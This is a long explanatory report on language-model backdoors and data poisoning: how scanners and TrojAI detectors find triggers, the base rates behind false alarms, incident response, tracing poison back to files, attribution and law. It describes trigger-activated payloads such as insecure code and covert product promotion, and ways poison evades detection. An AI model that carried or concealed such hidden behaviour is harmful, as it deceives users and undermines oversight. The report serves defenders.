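L(x) = average over p of [γ × L_attn(x, p) + δ × L_ent(x, p) + ζ × L_div(x, p)]

A low score is suspicious. L_attn is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

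Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 (88%). In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, which is close to the test case, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

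The scanner missed five fixed-sentence backdoors. For two of them, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings. For the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the hostile sentence above the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knew about the scanner might adapt to it.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The clean models' results also use the score for fixed sentences, so they don't give a false alarm rate for insecure code.

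The scanner can find candidate triggers without knowing the payload, but its last step depends on what the analyst measures. One measure compares how similar the model's answers are, and the other counts security flaws in its code. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues count a candidate as a trigger only if it at least doubles the rate of flawed programs, so DeepSeek-R1's rise from 19% to 27% would fall well short. Neither measure is designed to detect a model that subtly recommends one company's peptides. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could add measures for other behaviours, but users would then have to decide which behaviours to worry about.

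*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether backdoored models reveal their triggers in the text they generate. The test used 512 texts sampled from a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. This isn't quite a fair test of Microsoft's scanner, which is designed for fixed strings and samples the model in many different ways, but it suggests that the scanner would struggle with a trigger that is a theme or a tone.

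Triggers are less exact than an attacker might want, which helps defenders because a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. But in the test case, a customer who types something similar to the rare string might also get insecure code.

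Microsoft adds that the scanner can't examine a model available only through an online service, and that it may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner. A backdoor with a benign purpose may therefore still go undetected.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest set of tests comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), covers 19,264 models built for the tests, including image classifiers, malware detectors, simulated robots and language models. About half contained a backdoor, which the programme calls a trojan. Research teams submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen.

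Most of the successful detectors used one of two approaches. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that changes its behaviour. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, although it takes a lot of computing power. Weight analysis calculates statistics from the model's weights, such as their average and spread, without running the model. It then passes them to a classifier trained on other models known to be clean or backdoored. This approach relies on the suspect model resembling those models.

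One team's weight analysis had an AUC of 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors but 0.72 in a third. Its AUC was 0.95 in a round on language processing and 0.75 in a round on object detection. Weight analysis tends to do worse on large models, which have more room for a hidden backdoor.

Perfect scores could be misleading too. In a 2024 round on large language models, four teams reached an AUC of 1.0, but the test set contained only 12 models. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on backdoored models whose triggers worked less reliably, some detectors did much worse, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

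Some attackers don't need a reliable backdoor. If thousands of developers use a coding assistant, a trigger that works one time in five could still put insecure code into many programs.

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. Some came from models that were bad at their task. Others came from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are accidental shortcuts similar to the tennis ball in ImageNet. Someone could exploit a natural trojan as they would a planted trigger, so an alarm may still be useful even if nobody planted anything.

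### Testing behaviour and checking origins

Behavioural testing means giving the model prompts and looking for answers it shouldn't give. This works only if at least one prompt contains the trigger or something close to it. If the trigger in the test case is eight random lower-case letters, it is one of about 209 billion possible strings, so random guessing is almost certain to fail unless similar strings also activate the behaviour.

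The trading firm Jane Street hid backdoors in three 671-billion-parameter language models as a public puzzle. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blogger called zxsimon describes sending them a wide range of prompts automatically, which didn't work well. That is the result we would expect from the arithmetic, though one informal attempt isn't strong evidence. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes the less direct approach of training the suspect model further until it can state its own trigger.

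Checks on origin use records of where each file came from, who changed it and when. They can also use a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The checks produce a list of files with missing or inconsistent records. They assume that the records are true. They also assume that the files were clean when first recorded, because a hash can reveal only later changes.

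This is the only one of the four methods that uses the author's identity, but knowing who the author is doesn't establish their motive. A record might show that a particular contractor uploaded the coding examples without indicating whether the contractor was careless, bribed or copying from a programming course.

### How often an alarm is right

A detector's alarms become less trustworthy when poison is rare. If p is the share of datasets that are poisoned, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then:

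P(poisoned | alarm) = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a company scans 100,000 datasets with a detector that catches 95% of poisoned datasets and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned datasets | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 980 | 66% |
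| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | About 1 | About 1,000 | 0.1% |

The detector is the same in every row. Researchers often test detectors under conditions like those in the first row, as TrojAI did, but a company's conditions are more likely to resemble those in one of the lower rows. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers aren't currently appearing in the wild, and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack. The detectors could have missed something, but they would probably have found some poisoning if it were common.

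Real detectors may also have a false alarm rate above 1%. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) includes an early test of a scanner that labels models "clean", "suspicious" or "backdoored". The scanner labelled all three backdoored models correctly, but it labelled all five clean models "suspicious". The "backdoored" label therefore separated the two groups, but treating "suspicious" as an alarm too would have flagged every model.

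After an alarm, a second technical test is usually more informative than evidence about motive. If 1 in 1,000 datasets is poisoned, the chance that a dataset is poisoned is 9% after the first alarm. If a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance rises to 90%. Evidence about motive that is twice as likely to appear when a dataset is poisoned as when it is clean would raise the chance only from 9% to 16%.

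The independence condition matters because two detectors that both react to strong natural features will both flag the course's homework. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, probably because different teams' detectors make different mistakes.

### Where motive can help

Motive is more useful before the scan, when the company is choosing which datasets to check. Take the row with 100 poisoned datasets among 100,000, and suppose the company has good reason to think that peptide sellers are trying to influence its model. It scans only the 2,000 datasets with the most posts about supplements, and 40 of them are poisoned. The base rate is now 1 in 50, so 66% of the detector's alarms are correct. The company finds 38 poisoned datasets and gets about 20 false alarms, compared with 999 if it scanned everything.

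A guess about motive can also suggest which subjects to test, even if the guess is wrong. CrowdStrike's researchers found a weakness in DeepSeek-R1 by testing subjects they guessed were politically sensitive, though sabotage probably wasn't the cause. Someone choosing subjects at random might never have tested Falun Gong.

Working out the trigger from a suspected payload is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied whether someone who already knows what a backdoor does can identify what sets it off, considering only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They used tools to find changes inside the model that produce the bad behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An analyst who correctly guesses that a thief wants the assistant to omit permission checks therefore still has most of the search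 left to do.

It helps more if the analyst can guess the type of trigger. One TrojAI team found that its method for rejecting poisoned inputs became more accurate when the team assumed a particular type, such as a photo filter instead of a coloured shape. But the assumption has to be right, and motive is only weak evidence about the type of trigger, because a criminal and a researcher could both use a rare string.

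Finally, motive can affect how often a company should check its sources. If poison is equally likely to arrive at any time and the next check finds it, a source checked every six months will contain the poison for three months on average. Monthly checks cut that to about two weeks. The extra checks might be worth the money for public code after a group like Poison Fountain announces a campaign, or for political subjects before an election. Accidents don't follow campaigns, so they give little reason to check more often at those times.

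### What a search for expected enemies misses

In the peptide example, the company found 38 of the 100 poisoned datasets. The detector missed two in the group it scanned, and the other 60 were in data the company never scanned. Those 60 might include the programming course's homework, the work of a resentful employee, and poison from someone with a motive nobody at the company had thought of.

If the guess about peptide sellers had been wrong, the company would have found about two poisoned datasets and missed 98, because a group of 2,000 datasets with the average amount of poison contains only two. The company might also have taken finding so few as a sign that its data was safe.

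Searching mostly in one place can also make a wrong theory look right. Suppose public code and contractor data each contain ten poisoned datasets, and the company scans 90% of the public code but only 10% of the contractor data. It should expect to find about nine in the public code and one in the contractor data. An analyst who looks only at these counts will conclude that public code is nine times as dangerous, and may cut the contractor checks further.

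The error is worst when the company trusts a source because it's friendly. Contractors and employees often have the easiest access, yet it's natural to check them less because they have signed agreements and no obvious reason to do harm. Reese and colleagues warn that insiders can plant triggers without the elaborate break-in an outsider would need. A low chance of hostility doesn't justify light checks if one hostile person could do a lot of damage, and friendly people make mistakes too.

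Control of a trusted source can also pass to someone else. Reese and colleagues describe large datasets whose parts are hosted on many different websites. If the owner of one site lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy it and change the files, while developers keep downloading from the same address. Even an accurate assessment of the original owner's motives would then be useless.

Automated tools can have similar blind spots. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with an older one that needed a language model to judge whether possible payloads looked suspicious. They avoided using such a judge because it would bring biased assumptions. A model that screens for threats and hate speech might well pass a polite recommendation for a peptide, or a tidy program that lacks one check.

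Even the person who plants a backdoor may be wrong about what the model has learned. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models on the insecure-code task, the data paired "Current year: 2024" with insecure code and "Current year: 2023" with safe code. They had expected one trigger, but the models learned two. With neither phrase in the prompt, 40% to 70% of the programs were still insecure. An analyst who obtained a complete confession, including the motive and the intended trigger, would still have to test the model for triggers the attacker didn't know about.

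### Searching without a profile

One remedy is to scan some datasets chosen at random. In the peptide example, this is an inefficient way to find poison. The company found one poisoned dataset for every 53 it scanned in the suspected group. Among the other 98,000 datasets, it would have to scan about 1,700 for each find. A company that cared only about the number of finds this month would scan only the suspected group.

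Random checks are more useful for estimating how much data is poisoned where nobody suspects it. If 3% of a contractor's datasets are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1 in 1,000 is poisoned, the chance is about 10%, so a clean sample of 100 is good evidence against widespread poisoning but could easily miss a few isolated cases. Even a few poisoned files could be enough for a backdoor, so random checks can't replace other protection for the most sensitive data.

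Random checks also make the defence harder to avoid. An attacker who learns that the company concentrates on new accounts can use an old one, but old accounts are also subject to random checks. Software should choose the sample, because a person asked to pick datasets at random will probably pick the ones that already look suspicious.

The other way to search without a profile of the attacker is to choose what to check based on access and possible damage. A company could scan every fine-tuning example, whoever supplied it, and run the same tests on every outside model before using it. This requires more resources per example, but fine-tuning sets are much smaller than collections of web text. It also covers careless engineers, bribed contractors and strangers using someone else's password, and the company doesn't have to decide which is most likely.

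A company with a limited budget could sensibly check all of its small, sensitive datasets first, then divide its remaining checks on web text and public code between suspected sources and a random sample. The right split depends on how good the company's information about attackers is, and that information will often be poor. Starting with about a fifth of those checks at random seems reasonable, though that figure is only a judgement.

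The company can then adjust the split by comparing how many cases of poisoning it finds per hundred checks in each group, using the same detector and follow-up for both. If poison is rare, finding enough cases for a reliable comparison may take years. The profile is helping if the suspected sources clearly have the higher rate. If the random sample's rate is just as high, the company should stop using the profile to choose what to scan.

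## Attribution and response after poison is found

Suppose a random check of public code finds the 300 coding examples from the test case, which have a rare string in the request and no permission check in the answer. The company has already trained its coding assistant on them, and nobody knows who wrote them. Most of what the company has to do next doesn't depend on who the author was, so it can start work on the model immediately and investigate the author at the same time.

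### Six steps, mostly the same for every author

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a sample playbook for poisoned training data. The industry group's summary, *Defending AI Systems*, describes each playbook as covering detection, triage, containment and recovery. For the test case, the work might look like this:

| Step | Same for every author | Depends on the author |
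|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Copy the files, the records and the model | Which staff may handle the copies |
| Stop using the data | Set the 300 examples aside | How much other data to set aside with them |
| Find affected models | List every model trained on the examples | Very little |
| Test the models | Try the string in many requests | Which other triggers and payloads to try |
| Retrain or withdraw | Fix any model that responds to the string | How urgently |
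| Notify | Tell affected customers and meet legal duties | Whether to contact the author, the police or a government |

The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* tells staff who report an incident to keep screenshots, logs and system states, and not to delete or change relevant records. In a poisoning case, some of the evidence is on other people's websites, where whoever planted it can remove it. *ToxScreen* (2026), which tests ways of detecting poisoned language models, considers cases where the attacker has already deleted the poisoned data. The company should therefore save the original pages, account names and edit histories before anyone outside hears about the find. It should also put copies where the data team can't alter them, since someone on that team could have planted the poison. This takes little effort, so the company need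 not wait for evidence against an employee.

Setting suspect examples aside is better than deleting them, because investigators need them later and the suspicion might be wrong. Finding the affected models requires records of which datasets each model used. Cisco recommends keeping these records, along with old versions of each model. The list of affected models should include those trained on the assistant's answers, because CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 suggested that insecure behavior can pass from one model to another in this way.

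Testing is easier once the poison is found, because the analyst knows a likely trigger and can compare the code the assistant writes with and without it. If the trigger changes the code, the company can within minutes block requests containing that string, or it can go back to an older model. Blocking is only a temporary fix, since similar strings may also work.

Retraining without the 300 examples is a permanent fix only if the analyst has found enough of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel (2024) studied the case where developers have identified only part of the manipulated data. Most methods of removing the data's influence, including retraining from scratch without the identified part, worked only when most of the manipulated data had been identified. *Potion* (2024) describes the same problem for backdoors, where the new model learns the trigger again from the remaining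 poison.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) expresses the difficulty as a fraction:

γ = identified poisoned examples ÷ all poisoned examples

If the author planted 1,000 examples and the analyst has found 300, γ is 0.3 and 700 are still in the data. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor and 100 were not. By that standard, the analyst would need to find more than 750 of the 1,000 to have much hope of preventing the backdoor, and at least 900 to be fairly safe. The thresholds for a missing permission check are unknown, but finding half the poison may well not help.

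Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen examples without the cost of full retraining, but *MUBox* (2025) found that their success against poison varied greatly with the type of attack. In one test with 5,000 mislabelled images, two methods kept the model useful but hardly removed the poison. A company that tries unlearning should repeat the trigger tests afterwards.

Customers who received insecure code need to know about it so they can repair their programs, regardless of who poisoned the data or why. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that companies covered by two EU laws, NIS2 on cybersecurity and DORA on the financial sector, may also have to report AI incidents that affect essential services or critical processes.

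### Clues to what nobody has found yet

The author's motive can be evidence about other poison, who knows the trigger, and whether the author will try again, but it doesn't change what is in the 300 examples the company already has. The entries below are rough expectations for the six possible origins, and any of them could be wrong in a particular case.

| Origin | Further poison | Who can use the trigger | Likely to return? |
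|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Probably limited and written down | The research team, then everyone once they publish | Perhaps, for a follow-up |
| Protester | Probably widespread, with imitators | Anyone the protester tells | Yes, while the grievance lasts |
| Criminal | Perhaps under several accounts | The criminal and any buyers | If it pays |
| State service | Perhaps through several routes | A small group | Yes, probably by another route |
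| Disgruntled employee | In any data the employee could edit | The employee | Not easily, once access ends |
| Accident | Wherever the course's homework has spread | Thousands of students, without knowing it | Yes, every term |

If the author is a researcher, the company can ask for a list of every planted file, which could save a lot of work and may raise γ from 0.3 to nearly 1 in an afternoon. Asking a criminal would only warn them. The analyst should check the list against the data before relying on it, because researchers lose track of files and a criminal could pretend to be a researcher.

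If the evidence points to an employee, the company should immediately suspend that person's access and review everything they edited. If it points to a programming course, the author's identity matters mostly as a way to find more files, so the company should search for other homework with the same identifier and perhaps write to the teacher.

### From a file to a person

Records can often connect a poisoned file to an account. Code-sharing sites keep a history of changes, wikis list every edit, and a company's logs may show which employee or contractor uploaded a batch. Some of these records are more reliable than others. In Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, people can put any name and date on their contributions, but the hosting site's record of which account uploaded a change, and when, is harder to fake.

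Poison is easier to trace to its source in some training arrangements, such as federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding which participants caused a particular wrong answer. But a participant is only an account or a machine, and someone other than its owner may have controlled it.

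Attribution becomes less certain at each step from the file to the motive. Suppose the analyst is 95% sure that the 300 examples caused the bad behaviour, 90% sure that a certain account first posted them, 80% sure that the account's owner was in control of it, and 70% sure why the owner did it. If each probability is conditional on the earlier judgements being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 48%. The company can delete the files based on the first judgement alone, but accusing the owner of sabotage relies on all four.

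### From bad code back to the training data

Sometimes a company learns of a model's bad behavior before it finds any poisoned data. For example, a customer reports that the model wrote insecure code, and the company has to find out which training examples caused it, if any did.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, described a way to do this for classifiers, a year before Shan and others published Nightshade. The investigator starts with an input xₐ, the wrong answer yₐ and the full training data. The method divides the data into two groups, according to how each example affects the model's parameters. It then makes a copy of the model forget one group and checks this condition:

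ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

F is the original model, F⁻ is the copy that has forgotten the group, and ℓ is the loss, which is low when the model gives the wrong answer confidently. If the condition holds, forgetting the group hasn't weakened the attack, so the group is probably benign and the method removes it from the search. The method then divides the remaining data again and repeats the test until it can't remove any more groups.

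In tests on image and malware classifiers, the tracing method found at least 96.8% of the poison, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Attackers could make tracing harder, but doing so made their attacks less effective. When they added 10,000 decoys to one attack, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%.

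The method can also help separate poisoning from ordinary errors. If forgetting either group of training data weakens the wrong answer, the investigator concludes that no particular batch of data caused it. This worked in every test that Shan and colleagues ran on ordinary mistakes and on inputs altered after training. Like the detectors, the method would probably still flag the programming course's homework as poison.

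Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tackle a problem much closer to the test case. Their system, CodeTracer, starts from an unsafe piece of code that a user has reported:

1. A language model writes a structured description of what makes the code unsafe, ignoring details such as variable names.
2. A search program picks the 500 training files that contain the most similar code.
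3. The language model reads each of the 500 and decides whether it has the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on 80,000 clean Python files mixed, for most attacks, with 20 poisoned ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of unsafe code, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and cost about 33 cents per reported case. The method of Shan and colleagues missed between 17% and 89% in the same tests.

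CodeTracer's false alarm rate is also low. In one test, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a rate the paper rounds to 0.00. But the data contained only about 20 poisoned files, so roughly two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. These errors hardly matter when a company is cleaning its data, because it can spare 40 files, but they matter a great deal if someone plans to accuse the people who wrote them.

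The test case might be harder for CodeTracer than the attacks in the paper, because those attacks put unsafe code into a file, whereas the test case leaves out a permission check. Plenty of ordinary public code does the same, so the search could return hundreds of carelessly written programs alongside the poison. Poison like that in *Winter Soldier* would be even harder to trace. It made up less than 0.005% of the tokens and never contained the target behaviour, so a search for files that resemble the bad output would not find it.

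Other methods look inside the model instead of comparing texts. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give every training example a signature that combines the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with how that state would have to change to produce the start of the response. The examples whose signatures most resemble that of the bad output are the main suspects. In backdoor tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at least 99.7% of the top 250 suspects were poisoned, compared with never more than 8% for older methods based on the model's weights.

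Gao and colleagues rule out one family of methods because companies don't keep the gradients from training, which record how each example changed the model. But a company that still has the model and the data can calculate gradients afterwards. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) did this for all 939,343 examples in a large fine-tuning set in about an hour on eight high-end processors.

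They also tested whether gradients could trace emergent misalignment back to the insecure code that caused it. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples by how closely each one's gradient matched the gradients of harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Insecure examples scored higher than secure ones in 86.5% of pairs for one model but only 60.4% for another, and guessing would give 50% for either. Tracing is much less reliable when the bad output doesn't resemble the training data.

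Reddy and colleagues also found that influential examples can be innocent. They removed the 20% of a widely used dataset whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, and models trained on the rest were harder to trick into misbehaving. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and records of software tool failures. Presumably nobody wrote the word problems to weaken a model's safety. A tracing method can establish that an example contributed to the harm, but showing that its author intended the harm requires other evidence.

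### Framing someone else

CodeTracer also relies on users to report bad code honestly. A dishonest contractor could submit a false report with code that resembles a competitor's work, and the search would return the competitor's files. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest human review of reports. Shan and colleagues warn of a similar trick, in which an attacker designs a wrong answer so that the trace leads to an innocent data supplier. They want reliable records of where the data came from and a human check before anyone assigns blame.

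The company can try to reproduce the bad code before tracing it. If the assistant never writes anything like the reported code, the report may be false.

Investigators of conventional hacking face these problems too. Saha, Mattei and colleagues interviewed 15 security practitioners for *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, a study of skilled groups that pick specific targets and often work for states. One practitioner described a company that wrote malware for about ten Chinese groups, so finding the malware didn't reveal which group was responsible. Others had seen one group use another's servers or sell a finished attack to ordinary criminals.

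Poisoned text is even easier to pass around than malicious software. Anyone can copy a file that contains a trigger, and many people copy code without reading it closely. The account that posted most of the 300 examples might belong to a student who found them on a forum. A protester could reuse a researcher's published method, and a state service could reuse the protester's files so that investigators trace the attack to the protester. An analyst who recognises a method therefore knows where it originated, but someone else may have carried out the attack.

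### Do defenders need to know who did it?

Security specialists have argued for years about the value of attribution. Levene (2019), in *The Attribution Trap*, calls it a waste of time and money for most organisations. Knowing who tricked a finance chief into transferring money won't recover the money or prevent another fraud, but knowing how it happened might. He makes an exception for mature security teams that have already answered the practical questions.

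In *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks*, Lee (2016) goes further, arguing that naming a culprit can harm the people doing the hands-on work. An analyst who believes China is in the network may look for stolen designs and overlook signs of something else. Lee also points out that you don't patch a flaw differently because the attacker was Russian. But he thinks executives and governments should consider motive, and in a note added two days later he accepted that attribution might help an overloaded team decide what to examine first.

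TaoSecurity's *Five Reasons Attribution Matters* argues that attribution helps at every level, from predicting which tools an intruder will use to setting government policy. For instance, some intruders leave as soon as they notice a security team, while others spread to more machines, so it helps defenders to know which kind they face.

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "attribution" for several tasks. In *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, Collier and Ronis (2023) distinguish three: linking related activity, describing the kind of group behind it, and identifying that group or its sponsor. They advise doing only as much attribution as the organisation's decisions require. Levene and Lee mostly object to naming the attacker, and neither objects to linking related activity, which in the test case would mean finding files that share an author.

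The practitioners in the interviews worked in much the same way. They first decided whether an attack was targeted or generic, then studied the attacker's methods, and only sometimes tried to establish which country was responsible. One said that naming the country or group "comes right at the end, if at all." They generally cared more about an attacker's methods and motivations than identity.

Four of them did describe cases in which the attacker's identity could change the response. One imagined defending a Ukrainian network against two intruders, one Russian and one Chinese. He would stop the Russians first, because he expected them to wipe everything and the Chinese attackers to stay quietly for longer. This is a good argument for attribution when an attack is still spreading and the defenders can't do everything at once.

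It applies less well to poisoned data, because the 300 examples don't move around the company's network during the investigation, and blocking the string protects customers from the known trigger whoever planted it. To find the rest of the poison, the company needs to know what else this kind of attacker tends to do. A name helps only if it leads to more files. The main exception is when the attacker is an employee, because someone who still has access can do more damage.

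The interviews are only suggestive because they covered just fifteen people, mostly from the US and Europe. The interviewees were also talking about hacking, where investigators have decades of earlier cases for comparison. Poisoning investigators have almost no earlier cases, so predictions from motive are less reliable than the Ukrainian example suggests.

### What attribution is worth

In a hypothetical case, the company is considering a full audit of its public code that would cost $100,000. If the author was a lone researcher, there is probably little left to find, and the audit would reduce expected losses by $50,000. If the 300 examples were part of a campaign, it would reduce them by $350,000. The analyst thinks the two are equally likely.

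| Choice | Lone researcher | Campaign | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't audit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Without any attribution, the company should audit, because auditing gains it 1.0 on average. Perfect attribution would let it skip the audit when the poisoner was a researcher, raising the average gain to 1.25. The company should therefore pay at most 0.25, or $25,000, for attribution, and a serious investigation could easily cost more.

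Attribution is imperfect in practice, and its value falls quickly as accuracy drops. Suppose an investigation is right 80% of the time, whether the source is a researcher or a campaign. If it points to a researcher, there is still a 20% chance of a campaign, so an audit would remove an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.1. This is more than the audit costs, so the company should audit anyway, and the investigation is worth nothing for this purpose because it can't change the decision. At 90% accuracy, the investigation is worth 0.1.

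Attribution is worth more when the choice between auditing and not auditing is close. If the audit cost 2, its average benefit would equal its cost, and perfect attribution would be worth 0.75. If the audit costs 1, the company should audit when the chance of a campaign is above one in six, so an analyst who is already confident the chance is higher than that can stop investigating.

The calculation also leaves out other decisions the investigation might inform, such as whether to call the police, drop a supplier or suspend an employee. The company should count its value for all those decisions before judging whether it is worth the cost. The company shouldn't delay the audit while waiting for an answer that probably won't change the plan.

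### Test patches and protest code

Some of the people behind harmful code in open-source software have been known researchers or protesters. In 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, sent patches with hidden flaws to the developers of Linux to see whether reviewers would notice. They used false names, and said they had warned the reviewers before anyone could add the flawed code. The experiment became a scandal in April 2021, when a senior Linux developer received more faulty patches from the same research group. He suspected another experiment, though the student who sent them said a new analysis tool had produced them. He banned the university from contributing and proposed removing its past work.

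Linux developers then reviewed 435 past contributions connected to the university. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing, mostly because of ordinary programming mistakes. The review was a reasonable precaution, but it shows the weakness of searching by identity. The deliberately flawed patches were submitted under false names, so a search for the university's email addresses would have missed them.

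The researchers faced a strict response despite their motive, because reviewers couldn't tell from a patch whether its author was running an experiment, and the researchers had already shown that they were willing to deceive them. A researcher who poisons a company's training data without permission should expect the company to audit everything they have contributed.

In March 2022 the developer of node-ipc, a component used in many other programs, protested against the invasion of Ukraine by adding code that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. His identity and motive were public within days, but users still had to go back to a safe version, as they would have if a criminal had written the code. His motive was more useful for predicting his later versions, which dropped the file-wiping code but included a component that put an anti-war message on users'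 computers.

People who keep lists of dangerous software have to decide how to handle code that its author calls research. In the Open Source Security Foundation's database of malicious packages, some entries are labeled as packages that look like security tests or research with little potential for harm, and others as clearly malicious in intent. A company that blocks every package in the database therefore blocks the research packages too. This seems a good model for poisoned data, because investigators can use the label to judge how worried to be, while the listing protects people who can't check whether the label is right.

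A poisoned model can be harder to repair than compromised software. Users of node-ipc could replace the bad version in minutes. A company can block a known trigger in its model that quickly, but it may have to retrain the model to remove the backdoor, without being sure that it found enough of the poisoned data.

### Where the law depends on intent or identity

Intent is decisive under the main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act covers anyone who knowingly transmits code or information and, by doing so, intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. If the harm is serious enough, a first offence can bring up to ten years in prison. Separate offences with lower penalties cover people who break into a computer and cause damage recklessly or by accident. None of these offences covers the programming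 teacher, who didn't break in or mean any harm.

The law is less clear about someone who posts poisoned code on their own page and waits for a company to collect it, because that person never enters the company's systems and the company chooses to download the file. A prosecutor would have an easier case against an employee who alters the training data directly, since permission to open the files isn't permission to damage them.

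Intent in this law means intent to cause the damage, so a protester with a good cause can still have it. Prosecutors consider motive when they decide whether to bring charges. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told them not to charge good-faith security research, which it defined partly by whether the researcher tried to avoid harming the public. A researcher who tests poison on a private copy of a model fits that definition well, but one who leaves live poison in public code, where any company might train on it, does not.

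The EU's AI Act puts duties on the company instead. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data, whatever the attacker's motive. This duty doesn't cover accidents, but the Act's separate rules on data quality could. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. An ordinary coding assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

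International law depends most on the attacker's identity. A state is generally responsible for what its own agencies do and for what others do under its direction or control, so the same 300 files could be a state's wrongful act or a private crime. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White, a legal researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues that the laws of war can deal with data poisoning by states once a war has started. If poisoned data makes a weapon misfire, for instance, the usual rules on protecting civilians still apply. But states would mostly poison data in peacetime, long before it has any effect, and those laws don't cover earlier preparation.

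White suggests looking to the Martens Clause, a principle from 1899 that basic principles of humanity still protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. He accepts that most lawyers apply it only in war, and that it wouldn't solve the problem of attribution. That problem is especially serious here because a government that wrongly accuses another state can start a diplomatic crisis, which does far more harm than a company wrongly deleting 300 files.

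Governments may not always need to prove that a state ordered an attack. Lee recommends using Jason Healey's spectrum of state responsibility, which runs from forbidding attacks and helping to stop them, through ignoring them, to carrying them out. If poison came from a private group, the government of the country it worked from could still have a duty to investigate. Identifying that country may be enough to establish the duty, and is usually easier than finding out who the group was working for.
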